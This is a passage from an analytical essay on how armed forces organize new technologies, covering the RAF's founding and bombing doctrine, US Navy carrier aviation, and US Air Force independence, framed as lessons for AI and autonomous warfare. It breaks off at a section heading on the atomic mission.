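# How militaries build organizations for new kinds of warfare, and what that means for AI

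## Domains, services and doctrine: the concepts and the theories

Armed forces divide their work among organizations such as armies, navies and air forces, so governments must decide which organization should own each important new technology. In the twentieth century they had to decide this for aircraft, long-range missiles, satellites and computer networks. A government can give the new equipment to an existing force, set up an office or a command to manage it across several forces, or found a new force around it. Britain founded a new force in 1918, when it merged the air arms of its army and navy into the Royal Air Force. In September 2026 the US Department of Defense announced a command for autonomous warfare, so governments now face the same decision about artificial intelligence (AI) and machines that can act without a human operator.

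The military organization that controls a technology writes its budget requests, decides which of the officers who work with it become generals, and works out its purpose in war. Scholars of military innovation, who study how armed forces change their ways of fighting, have mostly asked why such changes happen. Whether the resulting organizations make wars, arms races or accidents more likely is a separate question, and answering it also requires theories of crisis and competition between states.

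### Domain, service, command, doctrine

A domain is a setting in which a military plans and fights as a distinct kind of operation. The traditional domains are land, sea and air. Space is a newer one, and the United States and NATO also count cyberspace, meaning computer networks and the data on them. Calling something a domain does not create an organization for it or give one organization a monopoly. The United States has had a separate Air Force since 1947, but its Army, Navy and Marine Corps also fly aircraft. AI fits the definition awkwardly because armed forces can use it in all five domains.

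A service is a branch, such as the Navy or the Air Force, that recruits, trains, equips and promotes its own people. A combatant command is a US joint headquarters, usually under a four-star officer, that directs forces from several services, either in a region such as the Pacific or for a function such as nuclear deterrence. Some combatant commands have a sub-unified command, a smaller joint headquarters for one part of the mission. In the American system, services prepare forces and combatant commands use them. The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 sharpened this split by strengthening the regional commanders at the expense of the service chiefs, according to *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018).

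Doctrine is a military's agreed principles about how it will fight and for what purpose. Many scholars infer it from war plans, weapons purchases and generals' speeches. Gallo objects that they rarely consult the field manuals in which armies write down their doctrine, and so mistake changes in national strategy for changes in doctrine. But manuals can also be misleading. When President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for guerrilla war in the early 1960s, its leaders announced excellent progress and published new material, while the Army went on preparing for the large conventional war it preferred. A written change is therefore weak evidence of a real change in doctrine unless training, purchases or plans also change. Young organizations have thin or secret manuals, so their training, purchases and plans may be most of the available evidence.

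### Four places to put a new capability

Organizational form means where responsibility for a capability lies. Independence means an organization's control over its own budget, careers and doctrine. The table below shows the usual US arrangement, from the least independent form to the most.

| Form | Money | Promotions | Purchasing | Training | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units inside an existing service | Parent service | Parent service | Parent service | Parent service | Combatant commands |
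| Central office | Its own program funds, within the defense secretary's budget | Services, for officers on loan | Limited: often trials and shared tools | Services | None |
| Joint command | Mostly the services, apart from a headquarters budget | Services | Services, unless Congress grants an exception | Services train individuals; the command runs joint exercises | The command |
| Separate service | The service | The service | The service | The service | Combatant commands |

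By default, militaries keep a new technology inside an existing service, which may use it only to support the service's current tasks. In the US Army, for example, advocates of the tank argued for years before the Second World War for a tank corps of their own. Gallo reports that infantry officers resisted because they saw the tank as a device for helping foot soldiers past obstacles. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that organizations in general readily accept equipment that suits tasks they already perform, as armies did when trucks replaced horse-drawn carts, and may therefore adopt a technology without understanding what else it could do.

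A central office can move money quickly and set common standards. But it has no troops, and its officers return to services that will decide their next promotion. Its ranking above a unit inside a service is only approximate, because so much depends on whether the current defense secretary takes an interest.

A joint command, by contrast, directs operations, but it generally fights with people and equipment that others have chosen. Congress can reduce that dependence by granting service-like authorities, which are powers over budget, purchasing, training or personnel that a combatant command normally lacks. US Special Operations Command, which opened in 1987, has its own budget line and buys equipment specific to its missions, but the services still promote its officers. Congress grants many of these authorities through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets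 defense policy and can also create commands and services.

Only a separate service controls an officer's whole career, from recruitment to the most senior rank. In the United States, it gives up direct control of operations in exchange. Elsewhere, a service headquarters may also command its own forces in war, which makes a separate service considerably more powerful than in the United States.

### Why doctrine exists, and what officers tend to want from it

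Griffin (2017) notes in *Military Innovation Studies* that scholars often call Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the father of the field. Posen starts from the claim that large organizations of any kind rely on standard procedures for complicated tasks, and that these procedures work only when conditions stay roughly as expected. Managers therefore spend much of their effort reducing uncertainty.

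Militaries face more uncertainty than most organizations. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, counts five sources of uncertainty and four functions of doctrine in Posen's argument. Politics determines whom a military must prepare to fight, and that can change quickly. Civilian officials who control the money may overrule its plans. Its members have mixed motives, including patriotism, pay and comradeship. They get few chances to practice realistically, because no peacetime exercise reproduces an enemy who is trying to kill them. Combat itself is confusing because reports arrive late or wrong, equipment breaks, and frightened people have to make decisions on which many lives depend.

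Doctrine deals with each of these to some degree. It directs preparation toward the battles that national policy might require, which also signals to allies and enemies. It shows voters and politicians what they are paying for. It gives commanders a shared method, so that units that have never fought together can cooperate on the first day of a war. It also gives individual soldiers and pilots an explanation of why their work matters.

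This reasoning leads militaries to prefer offense, independence and stability. An attacker chooses the time and place and carries out a rehearsed plan, while the defender has to improvise. Offensive operations also tend to need large forces, which justify large budgets, and their complexity makes them hard for civilians to supervise. Militaries want independence both from politicians who might interfere and from other services that might fail to provide a needed ship or aircraft. They want stability because a force halfway between two doctrines can rely on neither.

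When a new technology appears, these preferences give officers in the established services reason to resist a new organization, because it disturbs their routines and takes something away from them. But once the organization exists, its own officers have the same reasons to defend whatever doctrine they began with, so its founding years matter a great deal if Posen is right.

The French army chose a defensive doctrine between the world wars, which is awkward for the claim that militaries prefer offense. Kier's *Imagining war* rejects the idea that this preference is inherent. Kier argues that French politicians shortened the term of conscription, and that army officers turned to defense because they believed short-service conscripts could not manage complicated offensive operations. The historian Douglas Porch replied that the officers' belief may have been correct, in which case it reveals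 little about their culture. His *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* also argues that France and Britain lost in 1940 mainly because they executed their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. Neither objection shows that militaries always prefer offense, so it is safer to treat the preference as a tendency that depends on the force and on the limits civilians set for it.

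### The rival explanation: threats and civilians

Posen tested this organizational theory against balance-of-power theory, which holds that states watch one another's strength because no higher authority protects them. When a rival grows stronger or a new weapon changes the likely outcome of a war, political leaders worry enough to look closely at how their own military plans to fight. They then push for change against the resistance of most officers, usually with the help of a military "maverick," an officer with unconventional views who has the expertise civilians lack. When threats seem low, politicians pay little attention to military plans, and the officers' preferences prevail.

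In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen compared Germany's armored offensives, Britain's air defenses and France's defensive doctrine, and found balance of power theory the more useful of the two. That theory has fit American evidence less well. Gallo counts five changes in US Army doctrine between 1945 and 2001, only one of them in wartime, and concludes that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for such change. Kimberly Marten Zisk found much the same in the Soviet Union, where officers revised their thinking in response to NATO's without waiting for politicians to tell them to.

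According to Gallo, three of the four most significant civilian interventions in the US military over about a century changed its structure: the National Defense Act of 1920, the National Security Act of 1947 and Goldwater–Nichols. The fourth, Kennedy's attempt to change doctrine, failed. Congress can create and fund a new headquarters by law, but it has much less influence over how officers think about fighting. Posen's civilians may thus be more important in explaining why a new service exists than what it then decides to do.

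### Four schools on military change

Adam Grissom surveyed the field in 2006 and sorted its explanations into four schools, which Griffin summarizes. His scheme covered innovation in general, but each school also implies something about where a new organization will come from and how it will behave.

Posen's work founded the civil-military school, in which change comes from civilian leaders working with mavericks inside the force. Deborah Avant added that the structure of government affects how well officers adapt. A US president commands the Army but Congress controls its money, so officers who dislike an order can appeal to Congress. British officers, who answered to a more unified government, adapted better in the Boer War. If this school is right, a new military organization should appear soon after a threat becomes alarming, and its doctrine should follow national strategy as long as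 politicians pay attention.

The interservice school explains change by rivalry between services. In Harvey Sapolsky's version, change is a burden that a service accepts when losing money or standing to a competitor would be worse. Owen Coté developed the argument in a study of ballistic missiles. Gallo recounts a smaller example, the helicopter. After 1945 the US Air Force concentrated on long-range bombers, and the Army saw helicopters chiefly as a means of supply, reconnaissance and medical evacuation. The Marine Corps, which needed a role suited to the atomic age, worked out how to carry troops into battle with them and did so in Korea in September 1951. The school predicts that new organizations will form around missions with no settled owner, that their leaders will stress whatever rivals cannot do, and that the rivals will build competing versions. Samuel Huntington thought this rivalry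 had an advantage, because services that cannot settle a quarrel take it to civilians, who learn things that a single united service might have kept to itself.

The intraservice school argues that competition among branches and generations within one service decides whether a military innovates. Its main proponent is the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen, whose 1991 book *Winning the Next War* examined 21 innovations in peace and war. For Rosen, innovation begins when senior officers form a new theory of victory, an idea of what the next war will look like and how to win it. The theory will fail if the officers who practice it can't reach senior rank, so its sponsors must open a new promotion path that lets young specialists rise until they run the service. Two of Rosen's peacetime cases, the US Navy's move to aircraft carriers and the Marine Corps's move to amphibious assault, took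 more than twenty years. Civilians matter little in this account, except when they back something that senior officers already favor. A reviewer of the book noted that, in Rosen's theory, innovation also doesn't depend much on generous budgets or better intelligence about the enemy.

Rosen's theory implies that a new office or command should be judged by whether an officer can spend a career in it and reach the top. If not, ambitious people will leave, however much money the organization has. The theory looks less reliable on how long change takes. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that Rosen described the limits on how fast industrial-age militaries could change. Ukraine went from improvised use of commercial drones to a separate branch for unmanned systems in about two years of full-scale war, with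 many of the ideas coming from small units and volunteers. That is strong evidence that a military can found an organization quickly when its country's survival is at stake. It will take longer to learn whether the new branch passes Rosen's test, with drone officers going on to lead Ukraine's armed forces.

The fourth school explains change through culture, meaning an organization's shared beliefs about what it is and how it should fight. Kier's account of French officers belongs to this school. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff described three ways culture produces change: senior leaders deliberately reshape it, an outside shock breaks it, or a military copies foreign professionals it admires. If this school is right, two countries could buy the same drones and use them quite differently. A new service would probably keep many habits of the service its founders came from, and some governments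 would create one largely because a respected foreign military had done so.

Gallo argues that scholars have wrongly treated these explanations as competitors when they answer different questions. A shift in outside threats explains why a military changes at all, and rivalry and culture explain which change it makes. This seems a sensible way to use them, but a combination of four theories can explain nearly any outcome after the event. The predictions about timing, careers and rivals are therefore worth keeping, because the record can contradict them.

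### Escalation, arms racing and the security dilemma

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when leaders choose it. It is inadvertent when they intend an act but do not see that it crosses a line for the other side. For example, a state might bomb a radar station to protect its aircraft when the enemy depends on that station for warning of nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, such as when a machine malfunctions or a unit fires without orders. Differences in doctrine make inadvertent escalation more likely, because planners tend to interpret a foreign military's movements as if it followed their own doctrine.

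An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side arms in response to what it believes the other has or will have, so a state can race against weapons that do not exist. Many arms races stem from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself leave others less secure, even if none of them wants war. The others cannot see its intentions, so they arm as well, and the first state takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. The dilemma is worse when attack has the advantage over defense, and when the same equipment serves both purposes.

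The first of eight hypotheses in Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* is a related one, that the risk of war rises with the advantage of mobilizing or striking first. Some leaders will attack because they expect to win by moving first. Others will attack only because they fear that the enemy is about to, which is how Van Evera interprets Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967.

The historical record does not support a simple rule that offense causes war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) compares 1648 to 1789, when wars were frequent, costly contests of attrition, with 1815 to 1914, when they were rarer, shorter and more often decided in battle. If short, decisive wars indicate strong offense, then war was less frequent when offense was stronger. The paper's explanation is that offensive advantages widen the range of possible results, and cautious leaders avoid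 wars that could end in either total victory or total defeat. Van Evera's hypothesis is narrower. It concerns the advantage of moving first once a crisis has begun, so it can hold even if strong offense discourages states from starting crises.

### Three routes from organization to risk

An organizational form could affect these dangers in at least three ways, all hard to study for the same reason. Governments tend to create new forces when they feel threatened, and a serious threat can produce arms races and crises however the military is organized. The useful comparisons are therefore between different forms in similar conditions, or between the same force before and after it changed form.

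The first route is through doctrine. Leaders of a new service must show that it can do something decisive by itself, because a force that only assists the others has a weak claim to be separate. Long-range or early attack meets that need better than support or defense does. If the resulting plans reward the side that moves first, they make crises more dangerous. If this explanation is right, doctrine should become more offensive after a service gains independence, and the change should be greater than among officers who use the same technology inside an older service. An independent force that settles on defense, or a subordinate one that favors early attack just as strongly, would be evidence against it.

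The second route is through threat estimates and budgets. An organization built around one kind of weapon gains when politicians believe an enemy is ahead in that weapon, and its officers often have the best access to the evidence. Their estimates can favor the organization without anyone lying. Andrew Krepinevich, whom Gallo quotes on the Cold War US Army, observed that the worst-case threat, a Soviet invasion, was also the threat the Army preferred to prepare for. Researchers can test this route by comparing an organization's estimates with those other agencies made at the time and with what later proved true, then checking whether spending followed the estimates and whether the adversary responded. Competing services may each exaggerate threats, but they also have good reason to expose one another's exaggerations.

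The third route is control and safety, meaning who may authorize the use of a weapon, who tests it, and who learns of its failures. A single organization can gather the scarce experts in one place and make one commander answerable, but it can also keep its plans and accidents from outsiders, as Posen's account of independence suggests. Spreading the technology among several services is also risky because each may field similar systems under different test rules. The evidence to look for is which official could halt a system, how long news of an accident took to reach civilian leaders, and whether anyone outside the organization tested the equipment before it entered service.

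## Aircraft in Britain and the US Navy, 1918 to 1941

Around the end of the First World War, Britain and the United States made opposite decisions about who should control military aircraft. On April 1, 1918, Britain gave its aircraft to the new Royal Air Force (RAF). The US Navy kept its aircraft and gave them their own office in 1921. Twenty years later, the RAF had a bombing doctrine that its crews could not carry out and an air defense system that worked very well. The US Navy was ahead of Britain in carrier aviation, which Britain had pioneered.

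### Why Britain created the RAF

German bombers raided London in daylight on June 13 and July 7, 1917. The city had too few guns and fighters and a poor warning system. *The Development of Royal Air Force Strategic Bombing Doctrine between the Wars* (Robertson 1998) describes an outraged public and a government close to panic. Politicians wanted fighters brought home from France. Field Marshal Haig, who commanded the army there, and his air commander, Hugh Trenchard, resisted. Trenchard thought defense was a misuse of aircraft. The new service, the Royal Air Force, was a compromise between the politicians and the two commanders.

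Jan Smuts, a South African general, had studied the problem for the War Cabinet. In August 1917 he predicted that the bombing of cities and industry might become the main business of war, with armies and navies in second place. The government founded the RAF because London lacked protection, but it justified the new service with an argument about attack. Carter (1998), in *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive*, points out that Smuts's prediction tied the case for a separate service to strategic bombing from the beginning, meaning attacks on a country's cities and industry rather than its forces in the field.

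Trenchard at first had doubts about an independent air force, but in 1918 he took command of the RAF's Independent Force, which bombed Germany from bases in France. He eventually had to direct half its sorties against German airfields to keep enemy fighters away from his bombers. He ran the RAF from 1919 to 1929 and became its chief advocate.

### A doctrine that doubled as a case for a service

The Army and the Royal Navy spent the early 1920s trying to break up the RAF and get their aircraft back. Money was short. Under the Ten-Year Rule, adopted in 1919, the services budgeted on the assumption that Britain would fight no great war for a decade. By January 1921 senior officials were suggesting that the RAF was an extravagance unless it could do some of the older services' work more cheaply, as Jordan recounts in *The Air Defence of Great Britain*.

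Trenchard found the RAF a role in policing the empire. Under a scheme called air control, a few aircraft policed places such as Iraq by bombing rebels, which cost less than garrisoning soldiers there. The savings impressed the government. But the people being bombed could not retaliate, and Robertson argues that the officers who later ran the RAF carried the lessons of air control to Europe, where they did not apply.

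For a European war, Trenchard proposed to bomb the enemy's population until it forced its government to make peace. He thought the effect on morale would matter more than the physical damage. When the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three services, examined this doctrine in 1928, the naval chief objected that wars are won by defeating the enemy's armed forces. Trenchard prevailed, and the RAF's war manual opened by calling the bomb "the chief weapon of an air force." The historian Richard Overy, in *Doctrine Not Dogma*, concludes that RAF leaders believed the service needed its own doctrine to survive politically. They also had to persuade one finance minister after another that the RAF was worth funding.

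This seems to fit only partly the first route from organization to risk, in which a new service turns to long-range attack because it needs something decisive to do by itself. Trenchard preferred offense before the RAF existed. In September 1916, while still an army officer, he wrote that the airplane was not a weapon of defense. Independence changed the purpose of the attacks. In 1916 he wanted them to help the army, and by the 1920s he was offering them as a substitute for it. Robertson adds that his claims grew more extreme as the other services kept up their pressure.

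The RAF's estimates of the threat also helped its case for funding. In April 1922 the Air Staff, its headquarters planners, told a government committee that Britain faced almost certain destruction from the air unless it acted. Only France, a recent ally, had an air force in range, and few people expected a war. Carter shows how the planners then reached a forecast of fifty casualties per ton of bombs. They started from 27 raids by German airplanes, which had killed 836 people and injured 1,994. They left out 52 airship raids, which had done less harm, and the RAF's own 242 raids on Germany, which had killed 746 and injured 1,843. The raids they counted averaged about 105 casualties each, compared with about 11 for the RAF raids. The planners also added an allowance for deadlier bombs in future.

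The RAF based nearly all its planning from 1923 to 1940 on the resulting figure. In October 1936 Arthur Harris, later the head of Bomber Command, forecast that a first German strike would cause 150,000 casualties in London and possibly a popular revolt. The German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941 killed about 43,000 people in all of Britain over eight months, and no revolt followed.

Fear of bombing made British governments more cautious abroad. Robertson describes it as a paralyzing restraint on foreign policy, and Carter cites the exaggerated estimates of German air strength that preceded the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia. Exaggerating a threat can therefore encourage concessions as well as attacks. There was also pressure to strike early. Four days before the war, John Slessor, who later headed the RAF, urged the service to seize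 the initiative while it could, but the government ordered crews to avoid any attack that might injure a civilian.

### How little the RAF tested

Scholars of the First World War use the phrase "cult of the offensive" to describe the armies of 1914, whose leaders kept believing in attack after machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defense. Carter, a US Air Force major, applied the idea to air forces. He defined a cult as a belief in attack so strong that an organization stops judging its doctrine objectively. To meet this definition, the organization must have rejected available evidence against its doctrine, not merely been wrong.

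The RAF's exercises between 1927 and 1933 come close to meeting it. The Air Staff arbitrarily credited bombers with twice the killing power of the defending fighters. The fighters still intercepted half the raids, but the planners disregarded the result. Crews practiced bombing in good weather, with no allowance for enemy defenses. The 1932 exercise exposed problems with bad-weather flying, night targets and intelligence that all remained in 1937. Contributors to the RAF's own journal discussed many of these weaknesses, so its leaders could easily have known about them.

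The RAF did not start detailed planning for war with Germany until late 1937. That year the head of Bomber Command, Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, reported that he could not mount even a modest offensive without risking his entire force. His bombers could not defend themselves by day or find their targets by night, and most of the bombs in store weighed only 200 pounds and dated from the First World War.

Carter offers the cult as only one plausible explanation, and there are less dramatic ones. Budgets were small until 1934, and the rapid expansion that followed absorbed the staff's attention. A shortage of money can explain why the RAF had few bombers and poor navigation equipment, but not why planners ignored the results of exercises they had already paid for. Robertson puts more weight on inexperience, since few early RAF planners had ever worked on strategy. The service did little to correct this,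 because examiners for its Staff College looked for answers that endorsed bombing enemy morale.

### The Butt Report

The war provided the test that had been missing. German fighters shot down up to half the bombers on some of the first daylight raids, so Bomber Command switched mainly to night attacks. Returning crews reported success. In the summer of 1941 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, arranged for David Bensusan Butt, a civil servant, to check those reports against more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken in June and July.

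Butt reported on August 18 that of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* recounts that accuracy was best over France and fell to one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. The proportion was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. A circle five miles in radius covers more than 75 square miles, so many of the aircraft counted as successes had bombed open fields. About a third of the aircraft sent out had not attacked, and when they are included, the share that got within five miles falls to a little over one in five.

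Officers at Bomber Command objected that the weather had been unusually bad, that the photographs covered only a tenth of all sorties, and that squadrons tended to give cameras to their weakest crews. Harris later said the best crews got them. Even a large correction would not have changed the main finding, and Charles Portal, who then led the RAF, accepted that night navigation was perhaps his greatest operational problem.

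Portal's remedy was better navigation and a much larger target. In September 1941 he sent Churchill a plan for 4,000 heavy bombers to destroy 43 German towns and break Germany in six months. Churchill replied that the effects of bombing had been greatly exaggerated. The RAF nonetheless shifted from aiming at factories and railways to aiming at whole cities, as Trenchard had urged that spring. The RAF's own interests probably contributed, since evidence of failure became an argument for more bombers, but Britain had no other way to attack Germany directly in 1941. The Butt Report bears more clearly on the third route, control and safety, because an outsider discovered the problem almost two years into the war, using evidence the RAF already held.

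### Fighters, radar and the civilians

The RAF's fighters won the Battle of Britain in 1940 while its bombers were failing. Posen argues that civilians force change on reluctant militaries when a threat grows, and his main evidence is the air defense system behind the fighters. The threat was German rearmament. In 1934 a government committee calculated that fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning of bombers flying at 250 miles an hour, which meant detecting them about 70 miles from the coast. No human observer could detect them at that distance, and Britain did not have the resources to keep fighters in the air over every likely target.

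Scientists found the solution. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) describes the work of a committee that the Air Ministry, the RAF's parent department, set up in January 1935 under the chemist Henry Tizard. The committee asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio engineer, whether a "death ray" was possible. His assistant Arnold Wilkins showed that it was not, but remembered that passing aircraft disturbed radio signals. The two men proposed using this effect to locate bombers. By July 1935 their equipment could detect a plane 40 miles away, and in December the government approved £60,000 for five stations. Twenty were working when war began, at a total cost of about £10 million.

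Tizard's committee also helped work out how to use the information from radar. From 1936, scientists and pilots at Biggin Hill, an airfield near London, practiced turning radar reports into directions for fighters. By the end of that year, they expected to intercept 90 percent of daylight raids that held a steady altitude.

Politicians contributed by paying for more fighters. Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense from March 1936, reasoned that Britain had to survive a German "knock-out blow" and could then win a long war through its control of the sea. Fighters were also cheaper than bombers. Michael Trimble, a US Air Force officer, notes in The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* that Inskip bought more fighters than the RAF had requested. The Air Ministry was still objecting to the emphasis on fighters in 1938.

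Jordan disputes the view that farsighted civilians overcame an RAF obsessed with bombing. He argues that senior RAF officers disagreed about defense throughout the period and could outvote Trenchard, who wanted only a token fighter force. From 1925 the RAF had a command for home air defense, with observers, guns, fighters and a control network. Jordan cites the historian John Ferris's judgment that British air defense was already the best in the world by 1934, before radar. Hugh Dowding, the RAF officer responsible for research, released the first money for radar after seeing a demonstration, and took charge of the new Fighter Command in 1936. Because the system had taken so long to develop, *Invented and Predicted Futures* also rejects the popular story that victory in 1940 was Dowding's work alone.

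Dowding is consistent with Posen's theory, because he fits its description of a military maverick. But most senior officers backed air defense in the 1920s, which is harder for the theory to explain and fits better with Rosen's view that civilians matter mainly when they support something senior officers already favor. The timing partly supports Posen. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* links the 1925 command to fears of France, which faded after the Locarno treaty that year, and finds little further urgency until Germany rearmed. The 1923 force plan also called for 35 bomber squadrons and 17 fighter squadrons, so officers who believed in defense had won a share of the squadrons without changing the service's priorities. They built the control network needed to use radar reports. Civilians added the radar and, against the Air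 Staff's wishes, many of the fighters.

Fighter Command also counts against the simplest version of the first route, because an independent air force did produce an excellent defense. However, the air force needed considerable outside pressure to build that defense on the scale needed in 1940.

### Carrier aircraft under two systems

In 1918 the Royal Navy had more experience of flying from ships than any other navy. The new Royal Air Force (RAF) took over about 55,000 of its people and nearly 3,000 aircraft, and many of the navy's keenest airmen made their careers there. From 1924 the carrier squadrons formed the Fleet Air Arm of the RAF. The Admiralty, the navy's headquarters, directed them at sea, while the Air Ministry bought the aircraft and ran much of the training. Naval officers could fill up to 70 percent of the pilots' posts but had to hold an RAF rank as well. The navy opposed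 this arrangement for years. In July 1937, on Inskip's advice, the government agreed to return the Fleet Air Arm to the navy. The transfer took effect in May 1939, less than four months before the war.

In the United States, Rear Admiral William Moffett led the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until he died in an airship crash in 1933. The bureau handled the design and purchase of naval aircraft and argued for their budget. Moffett had been a battleship captain, which helped him win over other admirals. He also benefited from the campaign for a single American air force led by Brigadier General William Mitchell of the Army, whose bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test in July 1921. As the interservice school would predict, Mitchell's campaign gave admirals with little interest in flying a reason to support Moffett, because a unified air force would have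 taken the Navy's aircraft, as Britain's had.

A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers for aviators and qualified aviation observers, a lesser qualification that Moffett held. Ambitious captains responded by learning to fly in middle age. Ernest King, who led the US Navy in the Second World War, qualified at 48, and William Halsey, who commanded a fleet in the Pacific, at 52. This gave the Navy the promotion path that Rosen considers necessary, while in Britain most of the experienced naval airmen had left for the Royal Air Force.

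The US Navy also tested its ideas more honestly than the RAF did. Between 1923 and 1940 it held 21 large exercises called fleet problems, in which parts of the fleet fought each other under umpires. In January 1929 the carrier *Saratoga* left the battleships behind, approached Panama overnight and launched a surprise attack on the canal. The umpires ruled that its aircraft had destroyed the locks and that the defenders had then sunk the ship, so officers could learn from both the attack's success and the carrier's loss.

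These exercises suggested that whichever carrier force found the other first would probably win, since a few bombs could put a flight deck out of action. In February 1932 American carriers rehearsed a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and in December 1941 Japan's naval airmen carried out a real one. Neither group belonged to an independent air force. A preference for striking first can therefore develop inside an older service, which is evidence against the idea that it comes mainly from making an air force independent.

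Britain's doctrine for naval aircraft was more modest. Overy reports that until 1931 the Royal Navy used them mainly for reconnaissance. In 1935 it still expected them to spot for the guns, protect the fleet and slow enemy battleships until British battleships could sink them. American admirals also planned for a decisive gun battle until Pearl Harbor, but they had given their aviators more ships, aircraft and practice to prepare for a different kind of battle.

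| | Royal Navy | US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers, September 1939 | 7 | 5 |
| Carriers, December 1941, without small escort carriers | 8, after 3 losses | 7 |
| Aircraft on a modern carrier | About 36 on the *Illustrious*, 50 to 60 on the *Ark Royal* | Usually 70 or more |
| Naval aircraft | About 230 in front-line service, September 1939 | About 5,200 of all types, including trainers, December 1941 |

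The totals in the last row cover different things at different dates, so the number of aircraft per ship is a better guide. Britain had as many carriers as the United States but could launch far fewer planes from them, and many of those were slow biplanes. Even so, 21 Swordfish biplanes from the *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action in harbor at Taranto in November 1940.

### What else differed between the two navies

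The naval treaty signed at Washington in 1922 put Britain at a disadvantage, so giving its naval aircraft to a separate service does not fully explain why it fell behind. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 135,000 tons of carriers each. The United States had only one small experimental ship, so it could use much of its allowance on the *Saratoga* and *Lexington*, two very large carriers built on the hulls of unfinished battlecruisers. Britain had started building carriers first and had already used much of its allowance on worse ships, most of them small or awkward conversions.

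Geography and money both limited carrier aviation more in Britain than in the United States. American officers expected to cross the Pacific to fight Japan, far from friendly airfields, so they needed all the aircraft their ships could carry. British officers expected to fight in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, within reach of land-based bombers, and accepted smaller air groups in exchange for armored decks. From 1934 Britain was also preparing for air attack on its own cities, so fighters and bombers had a stronger claim on its factories than carrier planes did.

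Evidence from other countries fits the organizational explanation but does not settle the matter. Germany and Italy had separate air forces and no working carriers. Japan's navy kept its aircraft and became a leader in carrier warfare, although Overy notes that its admirals remained attached to the battleship. But Japan and the United States were also the two powers preparing for a war across the Pacific, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of naval ownership of aircraft from that of distance.

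The shore-based aircraft that the RAF kept after 1937 provide a better test, because geography made them more important to Britain than to almost any other country. Britain depended on imports, which German submarines had nearly cut off in 1917. Yet RAF Coastal Command began the war with only two squadrons for striking enemy warships, both flying the obsolescent Vildebeest biplane, according to its wartime commander Frederick Bowhill's *Despatch on the Air Operations Undertaken by Coastal Command*. Ten of its other squadrons flew the Anson, which had a radius of about 255 nautical miles and carried two 100-pound bombs. The RAF's preference for strategic bombing probably explains this neglect, since distance and treaty limits cannot. But the navy shares the blame, since Overy finds that its planners had given little thought to using aircraft to protect merchant ships.

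## The independent US Air Force and its nuclear war plans, 1947 to 1962

Airmen in the US Army had campaigned since the 1920s for an independent service like the RAF. They got one in September 1947, two years after American bombers dropped the first atomic bombs. By 1961 officers of the new US Air Force dominated nuclear war planning, and by official estimates their plan would have killed more than 200 million people.

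### How the airmen won independence

The airmen developed their case at the Air Corps Tactical School, an Army college for air officers. Its instructors taught that a modern economy depends on a few vital industries and services, such as electric power and railways, and that bombers could paralyze it with precise daylight attacks on them. Trenchard had aimed at civilian morale instead, but under both doctrines, bombers would win wars without armies. Meilinger, a retired Air Force colonel, explains in *Bomber* (2012) that the instructors treated this mission as a reason for a service run by airmen. He concedes that the theory relied on technology that nobody had yet invented.

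German fighters shot down so many unescorted American bombers in 1943 that the airmen suspended deep raids on Germany until long-range escorts arrived. Over Japan in 1945, General Curtis LeMay largely abandoned precision bombing and burned cities at night. The school did better at producing leaders. According to Hyland's *Creating a New Military Service* (2019), by the end of the war its former students included all three of the Army's four-star air generals and 11 of the 13 with three stars. So the promotion path that Rosen considers necessary already existed when the Air Force became independent.

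Military aviation gained most of its independence before the Air Force became a separate service in 1947. In 1935 the Army put its combat aircraft under one headquarters. In the first half of 1941 members of Congress introduced 15 bills to take military aviation away from the War Department, and the Army responded by creating the Army Air Forces under General Henry Arnold. From March 1942 the Army Air Forces ranked equally with the Army's ground forces and ran their own training and purchasing. Arnold was satisfied enough with this arrangement to oppose full separation during the war.

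Hyland, an Air Force officer, asks why Congress granted in 1947 what it had refused for more than twenty years. He identifies five conditions, all of which held for the first time that year:

- Air power had succeeded in a recent war.
- The air arm could already run itself.
- The leaders of its parent service, the Army, supported separation.
- The president actively backed it.
- The government was reorganizing its whole defense establishment.

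Most of these conditions had been missing before. Presidents Harding and Coolidge accepted advice against a separate service, and General George Marshall, who led the Army during the war, thought the prewar airmen had too few trained staff officers to run one. The last condition set a deadline, because the wartime arrangement rested on emergency powers that would lapse after the war. Without a new law, the air arm would have lost its standing.

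Hyland draws his list of conditions from one success and admits that he cannot tell which were necessary. Some may not have been, since Britain created the RAF in the middle of a war without first testing a self-governing air force inside the army. Hyland also finds that by 1942 the Army had addressed most of the airmen's complaints about doctrine and administration. Their strongest remaining reason to leave was that only a separate service could argue for its own budget before Congress.

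The National Security Act, which became law on July 26, 1947, was a compromise with the Navy, whose leaders feared losing their aircraft to the Air Force and the Marine Corps to the Army. President Truman had wanted one department with strong central direction. Congress instead gave the Army, Navy and Air Force a department each, under a secretary of defense. Meilinger recounts that General Dwight Eisenhower called the secretary "nothing more than a damned switchboard operator." James Forrestal, the first defense secretary, had fought to keep the post weak when he was Navy secretary.

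### The fight over the atomic mission

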